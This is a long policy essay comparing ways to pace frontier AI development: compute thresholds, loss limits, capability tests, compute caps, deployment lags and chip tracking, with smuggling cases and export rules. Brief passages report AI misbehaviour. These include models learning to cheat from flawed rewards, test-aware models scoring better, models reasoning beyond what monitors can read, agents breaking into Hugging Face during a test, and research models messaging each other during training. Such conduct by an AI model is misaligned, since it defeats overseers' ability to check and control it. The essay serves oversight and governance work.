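California and New York use a figure of 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute to define a frontier model. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than that, including some that advanced the frontier, and many took considerably less. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and attributed most of the recent growth in capability to algorithmic progress. The compute figures include training after pretraining, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong.

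Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If that continues, a capability that costs 10²⁶ FLOP today will cost, after t years,

10²⁶ ÷ 6ᵗ

After one year, the compute required is about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It falls below the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP when 6ᵗ reaches 10, which takes ln 10 ÷ ln 6, or about 1.3 years. The next table converts these amounts of compute into hardware. It assumes 90 days of training at 40% of an H100's peak 8-bit speed, with 1.25 kilowatts per chip, as in the cluster that Sastry and colleagues described.

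| Time from now | Training cost (FLOP) | H100s needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 16,000 | 20 megawatts |
| One year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2,700 | 3.4 megawatts |
| Two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 450 | 0.6 megawatts |

Training with 16-bit numbers would take about twice as many chips. Even so, all of these clusters use well under the threshold of about 100 megawatts at which Epoch AI starts to list American data centres, and the smallest would fit in one room of an ordinary office building with a good power supply.

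backslashN calls Anthropic's disclosure really bad news for international agreements that rely on watching large clusters. Plan A, one such proposal, would make algorithmic advances public on the reasoning that inspectors would be watching every cluster able to exploit them. If small clusters are enough, publication gives the methods to people whom nobody is watching. Another forum user replied that secret projects must be easier than Plan A's authors assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

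An authority could lower the threshold to keep up. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most companies, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently. He also said that relying on 10²⁶ alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules.

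But lowering the threshold once would not be enough, because it would have to fall sixfold every year to stay at a fixed level of capability. The world's stock of AI chips is also growing roughly 2.5-fold a year, if it keeps pace with new capacity, which doubles every nine months. The number of threshold-sized runs the world could carry out at once would therefore grow about fifteenfold a year. Most of the developers newly above the threshold would be universities, start-ups and ordinary companies far behind the frontier, and inspectors would have to sort through them all.

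One good reply from supporters of thresholds is that the most dangerous models may still be large. Vladimir Nesov points out that backslashN's claim covers only "most" Claude models, so the biggest ones may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. As an outsider, he guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that this year's improvements cut the compute needed by a factor of three. Matching Fable 5.0 would then still take 10²⁶ FLOP, and matching the current Fable 5.2 would take more. Our World in Data reports that Epoch AI's highest estimate for any model is 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and that about half of the notable models in Epoch's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest.

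Another reply is that efficiency gains may not carry over to small clusters. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little, or even do harm, at small scales and help more as training runs grow. In his hypothetical example, a method saves only about a tenth of the compute in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. Someone with 450 chips might therefore get much less than the 36-fold improvement assumed in the two-year row of the table. Developers also keep their best methods secret, so people with small clusters will tend to get them late.

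Finally, even if the last training run uses little compute, it may depend on a great deal of earlier computing. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning all consume it. A small group may be able to copy an efficient method that only a company with a million chips could have discovered. This is a good reason to monitor a developer's total compute, but a weak reason to limit single runs. An overseer can still use a threshold to decide which developers to examine, provided someone revises it at least once a year, but a threshold alone cannot hold capability at a chosen level.

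### Pretraining loss and OpenAI's common limits

Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures the result of training rather than the effort. The model reads text it has never seen and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. A loss of 0.69 means the model gives the right token a probability of about 50% on (geometric) average, and a loss of 0.90 means about 41%.

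In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposes loss as a shared measure. He argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, a huge body of text. Loss can therefore track broad progress, including abilities nobody has thought to test. Unlike most test scores, it does not quickly reach its best possible value, and developers can measure it before they start reinforcement learning.

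Pachocki wants developers to adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. A developer would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached some concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the current practice of checking a model's written reasoning. He expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

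OpenAI is close to that range. It published the loss of 13 models on text from its own software code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, finds that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. 机器之心 reports a loss of 0.732 for OpenAI's unreleased November model. At the recent rate, OpenAI would get from there to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in about four. But the recent trend is based on only a few models, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a concern that part of the change could be an artefact of measurement.

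Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, and he published Anthropic's own figures in reply. He objects to basing a limit on it, in part because loss does not account for reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
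| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had the same loss, 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Mowshowitz observes that the loss of OpenAI's models changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A loss limit would have reflected little of the progress in those years.

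Kaplan's next objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse. They could change how the training software reduces the size of its adjustments near the end of a run, train partly towards a different goal, or let the format of the test text differ from that of the training text. None of these changes has to weaken the finished product, and customers don't pay for a low loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a cruder example, a model that could be extremely capable but never writes the letter Z. Because it gives Z a probability of zero, its loss is infinite on any text that contains one. Auditors would spot that trick at once, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the training code and data, and sometimes train the model a little further to recover the ability the developer had hidden.

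Comparing companies is harder still. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's software splits text into many more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a document equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one company splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,500, their losses per token are 0.9 and 0.6. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily prepare a common set of test texts. An overseer would still have to find and test every new base model at thirty developers, including models they never intend to release.

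Kaplan also argues that a limit on loss could make AI more dangerous, because developers would put smaller base models through more intense reinforcement learning. A single flaw in how a training environment awards points can teach a model to cheat, and Anthropic runs thousands of these environments. In an automated audit of four models that went through later training together, the misbehaviour score fell as the base models grew, from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2.

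Kaplan accepts that this evidence is preliminary. Fable 5.2 also scored highest for awareness of being tested, so its better behaviour may partly be a response to the test. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan also acknowledges evidence against his view. As loss falls, OpenAI's models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for monitors to read. Kaplan replies that the monitoring models will also improve.

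Larsen and colleagues, who work with the forecasting group AI Futures Project, consider the same problems and still favour a loss limit. They expect auditors to notice flagrant gaming, and they think any real standard would give developers something to amend. They consider the limit a useful addition to other rules, though weaker than several of them. Pachocki himself listed the difficulty of comparing companies and the neglect of later training among the challenges, so the disagreement with Kaplan is mostly about how far to rely on one number.

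### Capability tests

Testing the finished model avoids most of these difficulties. A developer that wanted a low score would have to sell a worse product or mislead the testers, and Kaplan thinks auditors could catch that deception more easily than a doctored loss.

However, this test can come too late to prevent a breach. Anthropic's best public model, Fable 5.2, scores 179.4 on the company's index, but Anthropic already had an unreleased model at 181.8 in September 2026 and one at 186.3 in November. Only unreleased models would have exceeded a ceiling of 180, and Anthropic would have learned of the breach after training them. The tests can also be hazardous. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking one.

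Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, unlike temperature in degrees Celsius. A rise from 170 to 175 on an index may therefore be a bigger or smaller improvement than a rise from 180 to 185. This matters most for a rule that limits the speed of progress, such as "no more than five points a year". A fixed ceiling only requires the index to rank models correctly, which is easier but still not trivial when models have different strengths.

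A test also can't establish that a model is below a dangerous level once most models pass everything in it. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a forum essay, describes how developers and academics built ever harder tests to show tasks that AI still failed. By early 2026, models were close to the top of METR's main set of tasks as well.

Models also have to be tested under equal conditions. Even a careful comparison by a leading developer did not do this, because Anthropic ran its own models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's in the public one. With thirty developers, an overseer would need its own testers, with access to each company's internal tools and enough computing time to use them properly.

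### A cap on capabilities compute

The AI Futures Project prefers to limit the inputs to research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that each developer use no more than a fixed share of its compute to make AI more capable. Developers could use the rest to serve customers, run safeguards or support safety research.

The plan starts with verified compute allocation disclosure, or VCAD, in which a developer regularly reports what its compute is used for and an outside auditor checks the report. The developer logs each workload's chip-hours, chip type, user and model. It then converts the hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, sorts the workloads into categories and estimates how much hardware was idle.

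| Use of compute | Without a cap | With capabilities work cut to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the output goes into training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, other | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Answers to customers can count as capabilities work because a company may train its next model on them.

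The rule then depends on what counts as a capabilities activity. Larsen and Dean include any use of compute that makes AI more capable, even when it also makes AI safer. The main examples are experiments with algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, training stronger models, and running existing models to help with any of this. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets three requirements for a definition. Restricting the activities it covers has to slow progress substantially, the restriction has to still do so if companies rename or rearrange their work to escape it, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given job.

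The simplest definition that meets all three would count everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield want a narrower one so that companies can spend the remaining compute on safety and outsiders keep their access to models. That access spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do. If the narrow definition proves too hard to apply, they would drop the exemptions for certain safety and product work.

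Westover and Sheffield would rather count a harmless job as capabilities work than miss a job that speeds up AI. Counting a safety experiment against a company's cap uses up only a little of its allowance, but a company that finds an exempt category useful for capabilities can move thousands of chips into it, and its competitors will copy the idea. The drawback is that safety researchers whose work falls near the line would have to compete with the company's most profitable projects for the same small allowance. Westover and Sheffield also ignore activities that need little compute, which saves auditors many arguments.

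Small errors matter more under a tight cap. In the full version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that their basic method would not withstand a determined company, but that robust auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of all compute, a developer with a 15% cap could be using 21%, two-fifths more than the rule allows.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They use that term for the point at which AI systems improve their own successors so quickly that capability shoots up. The estimate assumes that the cap starts on time. The delay would also happen only if the cap bound every developer that could otherwise get there first, auditors caught most relabelled work, and research slowed noticeably with less compute.

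Nobody knows how strongly the speed of research depends on compute, and this greatly affects how long a cap would delay the explosion. A calculation much simpler than a proper forecast shows the effect. Suppose the explosion would come in one year without a cap, and the cap cuts capabilities compute from 66% to 15%, a factor of 4.4. If research speed is proportional to compute, the same progress takes 4.4 years, so the delay is 3.4 years. If speed rises with the square root of compute, the delay is about 1.1 years. If it rises only with the fourth root, perhaps because capable AI researchers can do more with fewer experiments, the delay is about five months.

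A cap set as a share of a developer's chips also loosens as the developer buys more. If its fleet grows 2.5-fold a year, 15% of the fleet will equal 66% of today's after about 1.6 years. Larsen and Dean say they are not very confident in any detail and that a year would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to set up a more durable regime, such as Plan A.

A percentage cap also treats large and small developers differently. Fifteen per cent of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents is about 260,000. A developer outside the agreement that used 66% of its compute on capabilities could match that with fewer than 400,000 H100-equivalents in total, less than a quarter of what OpenAI has.

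### Approvals, delays and software overhang

An authority could instead require approval before each large training run. This would cover models that a company never intends to release, including research models like the ones at OpenAI that began leaving each other messages during training in May 2026. Officials would have to decide before there is a model to test, so they would probably rely on the company's security, its plan for monitoring the run and the record of its previous model. Developers also extend the training of existing models, so the rule would have to define when a new run begins.

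Approval has a less obvious weakness, which Lifland (2026) calls software overhang in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. If a rule delays training runs but researchers keep improving algorithms, the unused improvements pile up. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP that waits a year for approval will produce what would have taken 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. After a two-year wait, it will produce what would have taken 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Capability then jumps when the authority approves the run. In the meantime, a spy or a departing employee could take the improvements to a competitor that faces no delay.

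Anthropic's decision to postpone its next large pretraining run by at least six weeks is a small example of this problem. If its researchers kept improving their algorithms at the sixfold rate during those six weeks, the run would start with the equivalent of about 23% more compute. Anthropic says it will put the time into security and alignment research, so the actual gain may be smaller.

Other rules let progress build up in other forms. Larsen and colleagues note that a developer under a compute cap could suddenly return its chips to capabilities work, and that a developer barred from using its newest models still has them. They don't regard this as a reason to reject a delay. An overhang does net harm only if the later burst of progress does more harm than the extra time did good, and an authority that lifts a limit gradually may avoid the burst. To address the overhang, they prefer to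 slow the research too, which is one reason they favour the compute cap.

The last rule in the table would stop a company from using its newest models to speed up its own research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo distinguish a lag from a freeze. Under a six-month lag, any model a company used for AI research would have to be at least six months old, or no more capable than a model that old. Under a freeze, the company could not use any model above a chosen level of capability. Amodei has committed Anthropic to a much milder version, waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model in capabilities research.

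According to Lifland, an auditor would have to establish that no internal job runs a restricted model, and that the company's staff don't use the public version of that model, or another company's newest model, to do research and bring the results back inside. Ruling out the use of other companies' models becomes harder with every additional developer, because each one may release something the others could use. A long lag could also put a compliant company behind the public. The best open-weight models trail the frontier by about three months, so under a six-month lag anyone could download a better research assistant than the company's own staff were allowed to use. A uniform lag, which also covers outside models, closes this gap only for companies that auditors can watch.

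elifland and romeo consider the compute cap about as good as a lag or slightly better, and say they may well change their minds. Leaving politics aside, they would combine the two, since a cap slows research at once and a lag has more lasting effects. Kaplan also wants a combination, but a different one, with loss as an early warning alongside capability tests, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

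With dozens of developers to oversee, the choice of rule should depend partly on how much work it takes to check. Checking a threshold requires a few records for each large run, so an authority could apply it to everyone. Checking a cap or a lag requires a log of nearly everything a company's chips do, plus people to judge the doubtful cases. That may be practical at first only for the five or ten largest developers. The authority could set the cutoff for including a developer by total compute instead of the size of a single run, because a company with a few hundred thousand chips can do frontier research even if each of its models takes little compute to train. It would have to lower the cutoff as algorithms improved.

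Lifland argues that nearly any of these rules would require an inventory of compute as well as a record of how it is used. Without the inventory, a developer could pass an audit of every job in its declared data centres and still run a forbidden job somewhere else.

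## Accounting for the chips

An inventory of compute starts with individual chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) advises governments to track chips and their supply chain rather than hope to find secret data centres. Developers can increasingly spread one training run over many buildings, and a determined government might be able to hide a building, but nearly all advanced chips come from the same few factories. Scher and Thiergart wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

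### From the factory to the data centre

A chip changes hands several times before anyone switches it on, and somebody could record it at each handover.

| Stage | Main firms | What a record could show |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | ASML | Which plants can make advanced chips |
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | Each model's speed in H100-equivalents |
| Processor production | TSMC; SMIC in China | Number of working processors |
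| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Memory stacks delivered for each chip model |
| Packaging and testing | TSMC, ASE, Amkor | Serial number of each finished chip |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Dell, Super Micro | Which chips are in which server |
| Sale and export | Server makers and distributors | Buyer, final user and destination |
| Installation | Cloud companies and developers | Site, rack and network connections |
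| Resale or scrapping | Owners, brokers and recyclers | New owner, or proof of destruction |

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. They think only two or three plants can run the process used to make most AI chips. The main exception is China, where SMIC makes Huawei's chips, so an inventory without Chinese cooperation would be incomplete.

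Packaging is the best point for the first entry, because a processor and its memory become one finished chip there. An earlier count would include processors that later fail. The overseer can also compare the records of separate companies. If a chip model carries eight stacks of memory and the packaging plant received eight million stacks, the plant should have produced about a million chips. To hide some of them, the packager and the memory supplier would both have to falsify their records.

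Factories already do some of this checking under American export law. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a presumption that advanced processors are restricted data-centre chips if their designers lack US approval. The factory or packager must overcome that presumption before treating them as anything else.

Arms control offers a precedent for monitoring the factory itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let inspectors watch the gates of certain missile plants for 13 years and weigh, and sometimes X-ray, vehicles big enough to carry a missile. But a chip fits in a rucksack, so gate inspections at a chip plant would be a poor substitute for the plant's own production data.

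### Keeping track after the sale

| Method | What it proves | Main cost | What the chip maker has to provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | Each chip has one recorded owner and place | Clerical work | Permanent serial numbers |
| Owners' declarations | What each owner claims to have | Owners' staff time | Sales records for comparison |
| Physical counts | Working chips were on site that day | Inspectors and access | A quick test for genuine chips |
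| Seals and cameras | Nobody has removed chips since the count | Equipment, and staff to review alarms | Nothing |
| Signal-delay checks | A chip is within a certain distance | Trusted servers in many places | A well-protected secret key in each chip |

MIRI's draft treaty describes how a chip register would work. Each government would list the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of its chips, along with the network equipment connecting them, and update the list at least every 90 days. An owner who wanted to move chips would give 14 days' notice and wait for approval, and inspectors could watch the move. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction, so that owners couldn't write off good chips as scrap and keep them. The register would need little computing, since the vehicle registers of large countries already hold tens of millions of entries.

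Owners would supply most of the entries, so the overseer would have to compare their declarations with the manufacturers' sales records. The serial number of every chip sold should appear in exactly one declaration. A number that appears in none points to a missing chip, and one that appears in two means that at least one owner is wrong.

Inspectors can then visit and count the chips. Scher and Thiergart say this could start immediately if governments let the inspectors in. They only need to test a random sample of the servers. Suppose a site declares 2,000 servers, but 5% of them are fakes. Inspectors who test 58 servers have a 95% chance of finding at least one fake. If only 1% are fakes, they need to test about 280 for the same chance. The inspectors have to choose the servers themselves. They also have to make the chips calculate something, because an empty case looks the same from outside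 as a working server.

Seals and cameras help show whether a chip count still holds in the weeks after it is made. A broken seal shows that someone has opened a rack, and a camera shows whether equipment left the room. But engineers in a large cluster replace failed parts all the time, so most broken seals will have an innocent explanation that somebody has to check.

A signal-delay check needs no visit. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives after t seconds,

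distance ≤ c × t ÷ 2

where c is about 300,000 kilometres per second. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip can't be in China. Its owner can delay the reply but can't speed it up, which means a chip may seem further away than it is but never nearer.

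The check is often inconclusive for honest owners. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, and cables seldom run straight. If the reply takes 20 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometres away, a range that includes southern China. The overseer therefore needs trusted servers near every cluster. A chip that doesn't answer may be smuggled, broken or just switched off, and someone has to go and find out which.

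The secret key is the weak point, because a smuggler who copied it could have an ordinary computer in Singapore answer for a chip in Shenzhen. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language version of the 2024 report, warns that the security of current chips was never meant to stop a well-resourced attacker from copying the key. Scher and colleagues expect that mechanisms able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop, though weaker versions might be ready in months. These could still be useful against commercial smugglers, whose laboratories are far smaller than those of governments.

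### The inventory balance

With these records, an overseer can do for chips what nuclear inspectors do for uranium:

chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips declared − chips retired

Epoch AI estimates that 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, though the number ever made is somewhat higher. One percent of those in operation is 160,000. Running for 90 days at 40% of peak speed, that many would perform about 10²⁷ FLOP, slightly more than Epoch's highest estimate for any model so far. A register that was 99% complete could therefore miss enough chips to train a frontier model, if one party held all the missing chips and could connect them.

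The balance is also a small difference between large numbers. If the totals for chips made and chips declared are each uncertain by 1%, and the errors are independent, the balance is uncertain by about 226,000 H100-equivalents. A calculated shortfall of 50,000 would therefore be very weak evidence that any chips were missing.

Growth makes this worse. If the world's stock grows 2.5-fold in 2026, it will reach 40 million H100-equivalents, and an average of two million will leave the factories each month. If new chips spend a month in lorries, warehouses and half-built data centres, the chips there would make up 5% of the stock. An inspector who had only totals could not tell these chips from stolen ones, but could do so with serial numbers if every carrier and warehouse signed for what it held.

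Nobody kept such records for the chips already in use. An authority could number only new chips, since these will soon make up most of the stock. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, the chips in use at the end of 2025 would make up only about 6% of it three years later. Scher and colleagues reply that the old chips could still train a dangerous model, whatever their share. They are right if the authority wants to hold capability at a fixed level. If it only wants to control how fast the frontier advances, the old chips matter less each year, unless better algorithms let them do as much as new ones.

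### How smugglers have defeated the records

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the resulting court cases show how such records fail. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) covers five prosecutions with 14 defendants. Some defendants have pleaded guilty, while other allegations have not yet been tested in court.

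The alleged tricks undermine different entries in the register. In a Florida case, the buyer on paper was an estate agency that had never completed a property deal. In a Los Angeles case, the shipping papers listed Malaysia or Singapore as the destination and looked valid because neither destination required a licence at the time. Prosecutors say a Houston warehouse removed Nvidia's markings and relabelled the goods with a brand that did not exist.

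The most instructive case involves servers made by Super Micro, an American company. In August 2025 its compliance team recorded 2,107 servers. Prosecutors allege that the inspectors saw dummies and that the real machines had already gone to China. A recording from that December allegedly shows a broker and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers between machines before a US Commerce Department inspection. The broker pleaded guilty to four counts. Switching on a few servers would have exposed the dummies, and serial numbers stored inside the chips would have made swapping the stickers useless.

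On 8 December 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges against another man, Shuwei Shao. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that he allegedly used his own companies to hide that orders were for Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and for customers in China. One of his co-defendants, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty, and another remains at large. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant in the case.

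Court cases cover only the smugglers whom investigators found, so they cannot show the total smuggled, but they do show the size of individual schemes. Taiwanese prosecutors allege that 74 of 130 servers in one case reached China. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of a Californian company owner over servers worth more than $300 million. At about $31,000 per H100, the price that MIRI's draft implies for 2025, $300 million would buy nearly 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.06% of the world's stock. A count of that stock with a 1% error could therefore miss even a scheme this large. Investigators found these schemes through particular shipments, buyers and recordings, and an overseer would probably have to do the same.

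Some advanced chips in China are there legally. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, notes that since January 2026 American officials have considered licences for some chips, including Nvidia's H200, case by case. Enforcing export controls only requires knowing whether a chip went somewhere forbidden. An overseer of all developers also needs to know about the chips that arrived legally, including the large majority that never left the United States.

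### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill now before the US Congress, would require location checks on exported advanced chips. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on these chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three kinds of mechanism: inspections, statements by companies, and signals that reveal a chip's location.

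The industry has given conflicting answers about whether this can work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could do it, but never put this in writing.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a forum post by someone who claims no legal expertise, raises a good objection. The bill requires only "periodic" audits and lets the Commerce Department choose the mechanism, so the department could settle for inspections that owners can anticipate. The stickers in the Super Micro case were allegedly swapped just before an inspection.

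On 8 December 2026, negotiators released a defence bill that includes the act and two other chip bills. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the bill was due to go to a House committee the next day and then to both chambers. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass it within days. If the March wording survives, the act will be the first large test of location checks, but only for chips outside the United States.

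### When the user is somewhere else

A location check can correctly place a chip in Malaysia while a developer in Beijing uses it over the internet, and only the user decides what to train on it. Chips can also change tenants within a day without anyone touching the hardware, so a register that owners update every 90 days doesn't show who is using them.

For years, American export controls did not cover renting out computing power. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security took the view in 2009, and again in 2014, that this was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore rent the same chip abroad.

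Overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies created a second gap. In May 2025 the government stopped enforcing a rule on worldwide chip sales, and some buyers may have concluded that these subsidiaries no longer needed licences. A year later, the bureau said they had needed them all along. Quartz (2026) reports that the question was whether Chinese AI companies had obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* says the number of chips that went abroad during that year is unclear.

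The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre supplying "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data centre that takes on such customers later also needs a licence, and data centres that already had such customers must get one within 90 days. Most advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also need a licence, unless the buyer belongs to an American company.

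"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 this is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. In 90 days at 40% of peak speed, those chips would perform about 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under half the European threshold for systemic risk.

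The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work over a network. On that wording, a customer could apparently rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites and stay below it. The rule also exempts systems that recommend products or posts, so whether it applies depends on what the chips are running as well as who is renting them.

Data centre operators have to investigate who owns or controls their customers, and this is probably the hardest part to enforce. An operator usually sees only a company name and a payment. If smugglers can buy servers through an estate agency, a developer can rent them through one too, and renting involves no shipment for customs officers to inspect. An overseer therefore needs a second register that lists who used each block of chips, when they used it, and who owns that user. The large cloud companies could supply much of this information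 from their billing records.

### MIRI's line at 16 chips

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is the strictest detailed scheme for chip accounting. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval for those above 10²². Within 120 days, each country would have to find and register every connected set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents, and house it at a declared site that inspectors can monitor. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger building and use them remotely.

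Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the threshold doesn't affect nearly all private individuals. It is this low because of the limit on training. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP, the level that requires approval, and two years to perform 10²⁴, the banned level. Someone with a slightly smaller cluster could therefore evade the approval requirement, but would need more than two years to reach the banned level.

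The same arithmetic gives a much higher threshold for cluster size under a less ambitious agreement. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure in California's law, a cluster that needed two years to reach it would have 1,600 H100s. This matters because small clusters are much harder to find. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and think it may become quite difficult below 100.

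A threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would cover universities, hospitals and ordinary companies. Seven of Google's TPUv7 chips would exceed it. If 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025 was in small clusters averaging 100 H100-equivalents, inspectors would have to deal with 8,000 of these clusters in addition to the roughly 215 large AI data centres. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could start with the largest sites and work down, though this would give owners of smaller clusters more time to hide them. In the United States, the government might also have to compensate owners whose chips it took.

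Under the draft, governments would also monitor sales of loose chips, because a buyer could assemble a cluster from small purchases. A 1% error amounts to 160,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 10,000 clusters of 16, each small enough to stay outside the register. The draft forbids owners to link such clusters, but inspectors can enforce that ban only after finding them.

Better algorithms would soon make even this threshold too high. If efficiency rose sixfold each year, the threshold would have to drop to fewer than three H100-equivalents after one year and less than half of one after two, and inspectors would be looking for single chips. Scher and colleagues assumed a threefold fall and still concluded that any tolerable system of inspection would last only a few years. Their treaty therefore also bans research into better algorithms.

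## Checking what declared chips are doing

A register can show that 20,000 chips are at a declared site, but not whether they are serving customers or training a forbidden model. Once a chip has finished a job and overwritten its memory, nothing on it shows what the job was. The overseer therefore has to gather evidence while the chips are working, without seeing the developer's model weights or its customers' conversations.

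An overseer could check what declared chips are doing by rerunning a sample of the work, asking for a mathematical proof of it, measuring the electricity the chips draw, or relying on functions built into the chips. Most published results come from one chip or a handful. Methods for checking inference are further along than methods for checking training.

### Recomputation

Recomputation means repeating a sample of declared work on trusted machines and checking that the results match. It suits inference well, because a model's reply depends only on its weights, the input and a few settings. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design on MIRI's website, combines network taps with random sampling from records that the operator has committed to in advance.

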